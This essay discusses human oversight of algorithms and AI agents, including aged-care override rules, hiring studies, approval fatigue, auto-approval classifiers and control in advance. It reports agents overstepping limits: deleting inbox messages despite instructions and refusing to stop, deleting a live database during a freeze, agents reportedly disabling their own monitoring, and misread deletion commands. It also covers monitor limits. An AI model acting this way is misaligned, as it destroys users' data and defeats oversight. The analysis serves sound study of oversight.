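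People and AI can also complement each other when neither supervises the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because doctors and AI made different mistakes that cancelled out. In such a group nobody has to judge whether the AI is right, so the result is better evidence for collecting independent opinions than for asking one person to check a machine.

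### Time and authority

The third step depends more on the organisation than on the overseer. If the manager needs five minutes for each of the 100 files, the review takes over eight hours. A manager who has two hours can spend 72 seconds on each file, barely enough to read a transcript, let alone play a recording.

A rule change can remove a person's authority to intervene. In Australia, assessors visit older people and enter their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, whose algorithm sets the level of home support the government will fund. According to HelloCare (2025), guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the result. From 1 November 2025, the assessment manual allowed overrides only for certain short-term services and for residential care. A message in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool*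 (2026) told assessors not to use the override function to change someone's ongoing level of home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

The same documents include a review by the consultancy Taylor Fry of data from 22,002 trial assessments in 2023. An important consideration in its opinion was that a person might still make the final funding decision. Taylor Fry did not examine whether the system was good enough to work without a person making that decision. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the government decided to remove the power in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget.

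The department argued that limiting overrides would make outcomes consistent and equitable. This argument deserves some weight, because research shows that overrides can make decisions less accurate and less equal. But an assessor who has watched someone struggle to climb the stairs may know something that the form does not capture.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report found that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The investigation did not test how often the algorithm's results were wrong, so it did not show how many older people would have been better off if assessors had had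 that authority.

Restoring the power has been slow. The Senate passed an override bill in mid-2026 against the governing party's opposition, and the minister promised a different mechanism (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). A Senate committee was still calling for legislation in November (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027.

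In the meantime the department began letting assessors reopen and amend an assessment. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* contrasts this with simply letting them overrule the tool. Assessors can now correct a wrong answer on the form, but if the answers are right and the algorithm weighs them badly, they can change the result only by entering less accurate answers.

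### How people use the power to override

Someone with time and authority may still act for the wrong reasons. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". For the hiring half of the study, each applicant added up rows of numbers for five minutes. For the lending half, each received money and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict the results, a "generic" kind that used gender and nationality and a "fair" kind that did not.

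Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third of the professionals got no AI advice, a third got advice from the fair model, and a third got advice from the generic model. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose did well, so they had a reason to follow good advice.

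Participants mostly did not follow it. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model. Participants also relied equally on the fair and generic models, despite the warning.

The generic model still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they had tended to favour women over men. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair model, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias remained. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the participants' behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that people are deciding independently, since they can reject most of a system's advice and still absorb its bias.

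Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, about as strongly with AI as without it. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and said they could not judge the AI or themselves because nobody told them how their decisions had turned out. Nobody in the study was made responsible for preventing discrimination, so the results may understate what a trained overseer would do. But a hiring manager with a vacancy to fill is in much the same position as the participants were. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the work for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

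Overrides in American courts show a similar pattern with higher stakes. Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increases the number of people in jail. Judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score, and defendants have no say in either the score or the override.

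A count of overrides is hard to interpret. Suppose 10 of 100 files contain a wrongful rejection. One manager overturns exactly those ten, and another overturns ten others. Both have an override rate of 10 per cent, but only the first has corrected any errors. In Australia, assessors have not been allowed to override the algorithm on ongoing levels of home support since November 2025, so an override rate of zero there does not show how accurate the algorithm is.

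### Quotas for agreeing with the system

Managers sometimes treat frequent overrides as a sign that staff are being difficult. Suppose an employer sets a target for the hiring manager who is supposed to check the tool's decisions, requiring the manager to agree with the tool at least 95 per cent of the time. In 100 files, the manager can overturn at most five rejections. If ten rejections are wrong and the manager spots all ten, five applicants still lose their interviews.

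The quota also changes what the manager wants to do, long before the fifth override. Each correction uses up part of a limited allowance, so it makes sense to save corrections for the most glaring cases, and the case of someone who scored 69 because of a bad microphone may not seem glaring enough. Sterz and colleagues suggest that, even without a quota, overseers who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand if they fear they cannot justify changing it.

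Requiring people to disagree is no better. Green notes that guidance from European and British data protection bodies treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. An employer might therefore require the manager to overturn at least 10 per cent of rejections. If only two of the 100 rejections are wrong, at least eight of the ten overrides will give interviews to unsuitable people. A fixed rate of agreement or disagreement can match the tool's real error rate only by luck.

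### Acting before the harm

In the Australian case, people made 414 requests for review between 1 November 2025 and 23 January 2026, and the department resolved two of them in that period, according to *Aged care assessment failures escalate as review requests surge*, a press release from The Nationals, an opposition party. Some requests will have come in days before the period ended, so the figures do not measure how long a typical review takes. But someone who asked in early November could have waited nearly three months at a level of support they considered too low.

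A right to review after the decision also puts the burden on the affected person. Twelve of the laws and bills in Green's survey give people a right to human intervention after a fully automated decision. To use it, they must know that the right exists, have the means to pursue it and live with the decision's consequences while they wait. The rejected applicant doesn't know that the software garbled the transcript, and so has no particular reason to ask for a review.

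A veto window lets the manager correct a rejection before it reaches the applicant, but it doesn't help when decisions must be immediate. Sterz and colleagues point out that a person who has only a split second to override an output may not press the button in time, and so lacks causal power even though the button works.

### Blame without power

When an automated decision goes wrong, the person closest to it often gets the blame. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. Green describes this as the first known arrest of its kind in the United States. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed its human operators. The police chief, who had also said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

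The officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but they did not choose the system or decide to use it in a city with a large Black population despite its known weakness on Black faces. Green argues that oversight policies encourage this shifting of blame, because an agency can praise the algorithm when things go well and, when they go badly, blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Austria's public employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise but called it a "second opinion" when critics raised its limitations.

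Australian assessors had less power than the Detroit officers. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the department forbade them to correct the tool's mistakes and then held them responsible for inappropriate results. An assessor who enters wrong answers can cause a wrong result, so the department is partly right. But that doesn't make assessors responsible when they enter the right answers and the algorithm assigns too little support. According to Sterz and colleagues, nobody is morally responsible for an outcome they had no power to change.

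The same reasoning applies to the applicant with the garbled transcript. If the applicant complains, the employer will probably look first at the manager, who reviewed the file and let the rejection stand. The manager shares the responsibility if the recording was one click away and the manager had time to play it. If the screen showed only a score, or the manager had already used the week's five overrides, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the screen or set the limit.

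## Goals and permissions for AI agents

A target can be a rule, such as the recruiter's cut-off for sorting scores, or a goal, such as "book ten interviews by Friday", which leaves the system to work out the steps. Systems that work out the steps themselves are AI agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Some of those actions affect people before there is any result to check.

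Most of the evidence on agents comes from programmers, who adopted them early. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the developer website Stack Overflow in which 31 per cent of developers used agents in 2025 and 59 per cent did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

### One task from instruction to result

Suppose the employer gives the recruiter an agent with access to the applicants' files and the company's email and calendar. The recruiter types, "Invite the ten strongest applicants to interviews on Friday and clear out the rest."

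The agent proposes to read the applications, rank them, invite the top ten and close the others. The recruiter approves the plan. After sending the invitations, the agent asks permission to run a script called "close_applications", and the recruiter approves. The script emails 990 rejections and deletes 990 files, including the recorded interviews. The agent then reports that it has booked ten interviews and closed the remaining applications.

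| Stage | What the recruiter can see | What the recruiter can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Their own words | Everything, including what "clear out" means |
| Plan | Four short steps, with no ranking criteria and no mention of deletion | Any step, if they think to ask about it |
| Permission request | The name of a script | Whether the script runs |
| Actions | A fast-moving log | Whatever the agent has not yet done |
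| Result | Ten names and a short summary | The invitations, with an apology, but not the rejections or (without a backup) the deleted files |

The recruiter could have prevented the deletion at any of the first three stages, but nothing on the screen gave them a reason to. The applicant with the garbled transcript gets only a rejection email, and the agent has destroyed the recording that would have proved the fault. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the person who delegates a task from the people it affects, and argues that affected people need their own ways to get notice, contest what happened and obtain a remedy.

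Agents have misread instructions like "clear out". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a software project. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as giving them more permission than was meant, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

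Users often can't tell from a permission request that an agent has misread their goal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, one factor was that the permission request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Approving even a short command can authorise whatever code is in the script it runs.

Some products let the user edit an action before approving it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this option alongside approving and rejecting. A more forgiving design has the agent prefer reversible actions, as *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends. If the agent had saved the rejections as drafts and moved the files to a recycle bin, the recruiter could have corrected the mistake after seeing the result.

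Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions it sampled from customers' systems were irreversible, and gave the example of sending an email to a customer. In the recruitment task, though, all 990 rejections are irreversible.

### When the user is also the overseer

The recruiter wants the interviews booked and is also the only person checking how the agent books them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that agent products routinely combine these roles, and that the work of oversight then makes people worse at it. The argument has five steps:

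1. The user must judge the safety of each action while pursuing a goal of their own.
2. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than the user can properly review them.
3. Repeated requests for approval lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.
4. People who hand over a task lose practice at it and lose track of its current state, so they are least ready to step in when something goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.
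5. Developers may use approvals as evidence of success when they train later models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful checking harder still.

The third step has the most direct support. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

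That is evidence of fatigue within a session, not of a lasting loss of skill. For the fourth step, the paper relies mostly on research into other uses of AI and automation and on developers' own accounts. The fifth step is a hypothesis, and the paper calls the feedback loop "potential".

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper replies that authorising an agent's actions demands more attention, over a longer period, than evaluating search results. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

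Better-aligned agents may still need vigilant oversight. Developers align models partly by training them on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical.

The proposed remedies include grouping related actions for review, enforcing breaks and having people regularly do the task without AI. The paper also recommends that whoever approves an output should not benefit from it. In the recruitment case, a colleague without a Friday deadline could approve the rejections. Involving a second person seems reasonable when 990 applicants are about to be rejected, though it would be excessive for booking a meeting room.

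### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly every permission request. The company's earlier figure was 93 per cent, and its August 2026 figure was 97 per cent.

A high approval rate does not by itself prove that people are careless. Like a hiring manager's override rate, it doesn't show which cases people rejected, so someone who approves 97 per cent of requests might have caught every harmful one or none. Repeated approval doesn't prove growing trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

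Telling careful reviewers from careless ones requires knowing which requests were harmful, and Anthropic's experiment provides that information. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent. The published counts imply that 110 commands got past both.

Anthropic sells the product that contains the automated check. The testers were not risking their own work, and developers might be more careful with their own files. But even a developer three times as likely as the testers to reject a dangerous command would have approved most dangerous commands.

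People who review an agent's code carefully can still approve its actions without close review. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. An action such as deleting data may leave no trace in the code, so reviewing the code can miss it. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved without close review more often than those who did not. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts and was not a representative sample, but its results do not support the idea that awareness of the risk is enough to ensure close review.

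Many users stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with about 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

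Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who approve every action have less need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if nobody watched more closely. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop using the product after ten.

Users interrupt Claude for different reasons. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 14 per cent, users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

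Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports in the study of damaged files. Because the study started from cases of damage, it doesn't measure how often automatic approval goes wrong. Its explanation is that people accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have defaulted to "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews actions for the user. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. For people who keep the default, Anthropic's classifier does most of the approving, so a high approval rate among the remaining requests would be even weaker evidence of how well people supervise agents.

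### Approving actions, plans or boundaries

Approving every action makes the user a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because nothing happens unless a person acts. But most of the user's attention then goes to harmless requests, and a recruiter who has to approve 990 rejection emails may stop reading them.

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, which suggests they examine plans more closely, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. *Waypoint* (2026) reports that engineers approved 82 per cent of coding plans in another system, which required their approval before work began.

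A plan can also make people less careful later. *Waypoint* cites evidence that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust, and that some developers, assuming the agent had followed the plan, put less effort into reviewing its code. A list of steps doesn't show which steps rest on guesses. The recruiter's plan would have been more useful if step four had read, "I take 'clear out' to mean sending rejections and deleting all files."

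The third arrangement is to set boundaries and have the agent ask a person when it reaches one. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) calls the permitted range of behaviour a "behavioral envelope" and includes checkpoints where work pauses for human input. The recruiter could allow the agent to read applications and use the calendar, forbid it from deleting anything, and require approval before it emails an applicant.

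Limits on what an agent may do need to be enforced outside the agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to follow, and nothing outside the agent blocked the deletions.

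Yan also tested whether ordinary users benefit from setting their own boundaries. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second relied on automated review. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

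The group that set its own rules had the weakest protection. It blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Based on Yan's totals, about 60 per cent of overreaching actions went ahead under users' rules, compared with roughly 40 per cent under action-by-action approval and 46 per cent under automated review. The rules reduced requests from 18 to an average of 10.9, but did not reliably save time once setup time was included.

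Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules mostly postponed decisions to the moment when people were worst at making them. Participants in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the study cannot show why this group approved more overreach than people who had written no rules. It also does not show that firm rules fail, since few participants wrote any.

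Automated review seems much weaker in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, but the tests differed. Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, whereas Yan's agent took everyday actions that went too far. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real actions of this kind, the company's classifier missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic advises against using the classifier in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

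The classifier also has a form of escalation, in which Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Until then, the agent usually looks for another way to proceed. This is convenient when the blocked action was an unnecessary shortcut, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that it can feel like overreach when the user objected to the purpose of the action. The paper also points out that agents can respect every permission and still exceed the task. For example, a rule that lets the recruiter's agent send emails doesn't determine which applicants should receive a rejection.

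Plans, firm boundaries and individual approvals work best on different problems. A plan can expose a misunderstanding before work starts, and a firm boundary can prevent actions the user never wants, such as deleting applicants' files. Users can then reserve individual approval for the few actions that are hard to reverse or affect someone else. Developers seem to want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, in more than half of the responses they wanted agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. People disagree about whether boundaries that a person sets in advance give sufficient control when no one is watching.

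### Measuring the response at control points

An agent that pauses for approval is useful only if it then does what the user says. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, propose a way to measure this. They divide an agent's work into segments, each with a control point where the user can choose between options, confirm an action or redirect the work. Their measure of "response steerability" is:

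S = average of sim(τ′, τ*)

Here τ′ is the sequence of actions the agent takes after the user intervenes, τ* is a reference sequence that reflects what the user wanted, and sim measures how similar the two are. The average covers different interventions at different control points.

Suppose the recruiter's agent pauses at two control points, and similarity is the share of its actions that match the recruiter's instructions. At the first, the recruiter asks it to move the interviews to the afternoon, and it does, so the similarity is 1. At the second, the recruiter asks it to close the applications, save the rejections as drafts, archive the files and report back. The agent deletes the files instead of archiving them but does the rest as asked, so the similarity is 0.75. The average is 0.875.

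That score looks respectable even though the agent deleted 990 files. To be useful, the measure would have to give more weight to serious or irreversible mistakes. Someone also has to write the reference sequence, which is difficult when there are many acceptable ways to do the task.

Where the agent pauses also matters. An agent that asks about interview times but not about deletion could follow every correction and still do serious harm. Wang and colleagues suggest a second measure, which compares the agent's control points with those in an expert's demonstration. Neither measure would show whether the recruiter had the knowledge, time and motivation to use a control point well, but together they would at least distinguish an agent that ignores corrections from a user who never makes any.

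### Goals that form during the work

So far the recruiter has known what they wanted, even if they expressed it badly. But people sometimes discover what they want only by seeing what they get. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, call this target emergence. In their example, someone asks an image generator for a modern coffee shop. After looking at several images, which may match the request perfectly, the person realises they want a warm, quiet neighbourhood café instead.

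Fourati and colleagues represent the change like this:

Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ)

Gₜ₊₁ is the target in the next round of work, Hₜ is the history so far, including the outputs and the person's reactions to them, and Φ is the process that updates the target. A fixed target would stay the same regardless of the history.

They distinguish three ways a target can emerge. A target is "revealed" when the person already had it but could not express it. It is "refined" when a vague aim becomes specific, as when "persuasive" comes to mean clear, rigorous and accessible. It is "constituted" when the standard itself changes, as when a designer who wanted a minimalist page decides that accessibility matters more.

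For many revealed targets, Fourati and colleagues accept the objection that a sufficiently good model could infer what the person wants. For the others, they imagine a system that correctly predicts the final preference and produces the neighbourhood café at once. The person might still reject the café because they have not yet made the comparisons that would lead them to prefer it. This argument is theoretical, and it is more convincing for matters of taste than for routine tasks such as booking a room.

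People sometimes change their goals while an agent is working. In Anthropic's data, 5 per cent of interruptions were to change the requirements. When Claude paused by itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35 per cent of the time. Such a choice gives the user a chance to reconsider the goal, though the figure doesn't show how often anyone did.

Changing an agent's goal partway through recruitment can help the recruiter and harm applicants. Suppose an agent screens 1,000 applicants, recommends ten and rejects the rest. The recruiter reads the recommendations and realises that the job mainly requires someone good with customers. The new target is better, but some of the 990 people already rejected may be excellent with customers. If the agent had held the rejections until the recruiter was sure of the standard, it could have ranked all the applicants again before anyone lost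 a chance at the job.

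## The dispute over whether control in advance is enough

A recruiter who sets a cut-off, or tells an agent what it may not delete, and then leaves the system to run has control only in advance. Some writers think this can be enough, because a person chose the standard and the system only applies it. Others object that nobody can then help an applicant for whom the standard gives the wrong result.

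### What control in advance can change

Baum and Laux describe control in advance as setting constraints, permissions or other parameters before a system runs. The person shapes the range of decisions the system may reach without taking part in any of them. In their emergency-braking example, the driver has no time to approve or veto the braking, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres a second. But the driver may be able to change the system's sensitivity or the distance at which it brakes, perhaps within legal limits. A longer distance will probably prevent more collisions but cause more needless stops, and the driver can shorten it after a week of them.

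Being able to revise the setting matters because every design choice also constrains what a system does later. Baum and Laux distinguish control in advance from design by requiring that the person acts on a process already in service, has a specific use in mind, and can inspect the results and change the constraint. A recruiter meets all three conditions by setting a cut-off for one vacancy, looking at who passed and adjusting it before the next batch. By contrast, an engineer who permanently fixes a cut-off of 70 for every customer is designing the product.

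Baum and Laux hold that control in advance, unlike a veto, never makes a person causally necessary for an individual decision. But if a recruiter raised the tool's cut-off from its default of 60 to 70, an applicant who scored 69 would have passed had the recruiter kept the default. Baum and Laux could reply that the new cut-off is by then part of the process, and that the recruiter did nothing to this case in particular. That seems right, but it means that someone who sets a target can cause a rejection and have no way to prevent it without also preventing others.

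Such control counts as oversight only if the person also meets Baum and Laux's definition of a human overseer, which requires someone prepared to monitor the system and able to reduce its risks substantially. A recruiter who enters "70" and does nothing further does not meet this definition, but one who knows the tool's common faults, checks a sample of transcripts after each batch and can suspend the tool might.

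It is hard to be more definite, because Baum and Laux also describe a person who controls in advance as not monitoring during the run. Control in advance can be oversight if inspecting results between runs counts as monitoring, but not if monitoring has to happen during the run. They seem to favour the first reading, since they expect "anticipatory oversight" to remain workable for agents that act too fast for anyone to react. They also acknowledge that there is no established answer to how safe is safe enough, which makes "substantially" hard to apply.

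### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control does not require anyone to act at the moment of decision. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set it out in *Meaningful human control over autonomous systems* (2018), drawing on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) summarises that theory as two requirements: the process leading to an action must recognise and respond to reasons for and against the action, and it must be the person's own.

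Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these requirements into two conditions for automated systems:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts of the situation it is in.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and how it may affect people, and recognises that others can hold them responsible for those effects.

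With some targets, a target-setter could meet both conditions without looking at a single case. Suppose the job is driving a van and the recruiter sets the tool to reject anyone without a driving licence. As long as the records are accurate, the tool tracks the employer's reason very well. The cut-off of 70 tracks the recruiter's reason less well. The recruiter wanted to reject people who were less likely to do the job well, but the tool applied the cut-off correctly and still rejected one applicant because of a garbled transcript.

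It also matters whose reasons the system tracks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's principal, who has the authority to set or revise its goal, from its beneficiaries, whose interests it should serve. Here the employer is the principal, and the recruiter acts on its behalf. The applicants may not even be beneficiaries, since the employer bought the tool to save time. If only the employer's reasons count, the tool could satisfy the tracking condition even if it rejected a suitable applicant because the shortlist was already long enough.

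Tracing can fail even when the employer has a record of who chose every setting. The recruiter knows what the job requires but may not know that poor audio tends to lower the scores of applicants whose first language is not English. The software company may know about the audio problem but does not know about this vacancy. If so, neither fully understands how the tool will affect these applicants. The company could help by telling the recruiter how often transcripts fail and which applicants are affected.

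An organisation can be liable even if nobody in it meets the tracing condition. Li and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. The passenger could therefore hold the airline to account, but the ruling does not show that anyone there controlled what the chatbot told people.

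### Authority, audits and consistency

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr defended control through objectives in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), which concerns American government agencies. A machine-learning algorithm's objective has to come from an official, who must specify it precisely enough for a computer to pursue. They argued that officials who do this keep their authority even if the algorithm works out every individual result.

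Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think people can delegate execution, checking and routine decisions, but that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise a system's purposes. They argue that when software can check every output against a specification, as in reconciling payments, the run may need almost no outside checks. The remaining risk is that the specification does not match what people wanted.

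That risk can be large. Authority over an objective does not guarantee that the objective is good. The hospital that ranked patients by predicted spending had authority over its care programme, but the ranking favoured healthier White patients over sicker Black patients.

Supporters of control in advance can answer that a stated objective at least makes such faults easier to find. Researchers knew that the hospital's algorithm predicted cost, so they could train another model to predict illness and compare the two. An auditor could likewise rerun the recruiter's tool with cut-offs of 60, 65 and 70 to see who would have passed under each, whereas nobody can rerun a manager's past judgement.

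Case-by-case discretion can also be inconsistent. Suppose two managers are each randomly assigned 50 borderline rejections, and one overturns 20 while the other overturns 5. An applicant then has a 40 or a 10 per cent chance of an interview, depending on which manager reviews the file. A single rule would remove that difference. Australia's health department gave consistency as a reason for restricting overrides of its aged-care algorithm.

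But a rule treats equally good applicants equally only if the data describe them accurately. Unlike a cut-off, a manager who plays the recordings can allow for a bad microphone. Which arrangement is fairer depends on whether the managers' disagreements or the tool's faults do more harm. An employer could estimate this by having both managers judge the same sample of files, with the recordings, and comparing their answers with the tool's.

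### The case nobody foresaw

Even a careful recruiter cannot write a rule for every problem, and some problems cannot be detected by any rule that uses only the system's own data. Li and colleagues state this second point as a formal result. Suppose two runs of a system leave identical internal records, but the system kept to its goal in only one. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same answer for both runs, so it will be wrong about one of them, and adding more monitors that read the same record does not help.

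The same problem can arise with two applicants, one who gives a confused answer and another whose clear answer is broken up by a bad connection. If the software produces the same transcript for both, the recruiter cannot write a rule that distinguishes them using transcripts alone. A person or another program has to check the recording.

A supporter of control in advance can accept this and suggest a better target, such as "hold any application with poor audio for a person to review". That might well have saved the applicant who scored 69. But it works only if a person reviews those applications, so it is no longer control in advance alone. The recruiter also has to know, before setting the target, that audio can fail. A recruiter who learns this from a complaint can revise the target for the next vacancy, but the applicant who complained may already have lost the job.

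A setting chosen in advance may be the best control available when nobody could intervene in time, as with emergency braking. This reasoning is good when applied to cars but weak when applied to recruitment, where a rejection email can easily wait a day for human review.

Li and colleagues also estimate how long a system can work before someone or something needs to check it. They consider a chain of steps, each of which is correct with probability at least p if all the earlier ones were correct. The probability that L steps in a row are all correct is then at least pᴸ. To keep that guarantee at or above a chosen level τ, the longest stretch between checks is:

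L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

If each step is 95 per cent reliable (p = 0.95) and the required chance of an error-free stretch is 50 per cent (τ = 0.5), a check is due after 13 steps. These values are illustrative, and 50 per cent would be far too low for many purposes. Requiring 90 per cent would allow only two steps between checks, or ten if each step were 99 per cent reliable.

Frequent checks do not necessarily produce a better final result. Suppose a task has 100 steps, p is 0.95 and each check corrects at least 99 per cent of the errors it encounters. With a check after every 13 steps, the risk that at least one check leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8 per cent. With a single check at the end, the risk is at most 1.0 per cent, because only one check can fail. But this assumes that the final check can correct errors across 100 steps as reliably as across 13. A final check would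 also come too late if the recruiter's agent emailed a rejection at step 20. Li and colleagues recommend checking before any serious irreversible action, and mention a coding agent that deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes.

They also prove that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will keep to a fixed goal forever. This is not a strong argument against leaving a tool to run overnight, because people can still get guarantees that cover a limited period or hold with a stated probability.

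### Whether the affected person has a say

A legitimate authority can choose a target, auditors can check it and software can apply it consistently, yet the applicants subject to it may have had no say in it. Li and colleagues' framework does not cover whether the principal's standard is legitimate, which they leave for society to judge.

Reviewing individual cases does not necessarily solve this, since applicants do not choose the reviewer either. A target may even give people more influence if the employer publishes it early enough. For example, before the tool rejects anyone, a trade union could object to giving a video interview 20 per cent of the weight. If the employer lowered the weight, every applicant with a poor internet connection would benefit, including people who would never have complained.

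Consultation of this kind works for complaints about the rule, but it cannot help with a complaint that the software garbled one applicant's transcript, because nobody knew about the error when the employer was choosing the weights. Even if the weights were published, the applicant would still need to find out what the tool had recorded and have someone correct it.

### Weapons that select their targets after activation

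The longest-running dispute over control in advance concerns autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. By 2014 the phrase was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and it later spread to other uses of AI. It still has no generally accepted definition and is not part of existing international humanitarian law, which regulates the conduct of war.

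*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. Its user does not choose the particular person or object it hits, and probably will not know exactly when or where it will strike. The recruiter is in a similar position when setting a cut-off, though with far less at stake.

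The ICRC partly agrees with Coglianese and Lehr, since it maintains that a human always makes the decision to launch and remains accountable for it. But because nobody has to intervene after activation, the ICRC says the user must also judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. It thinks this is possible only under strict limits.

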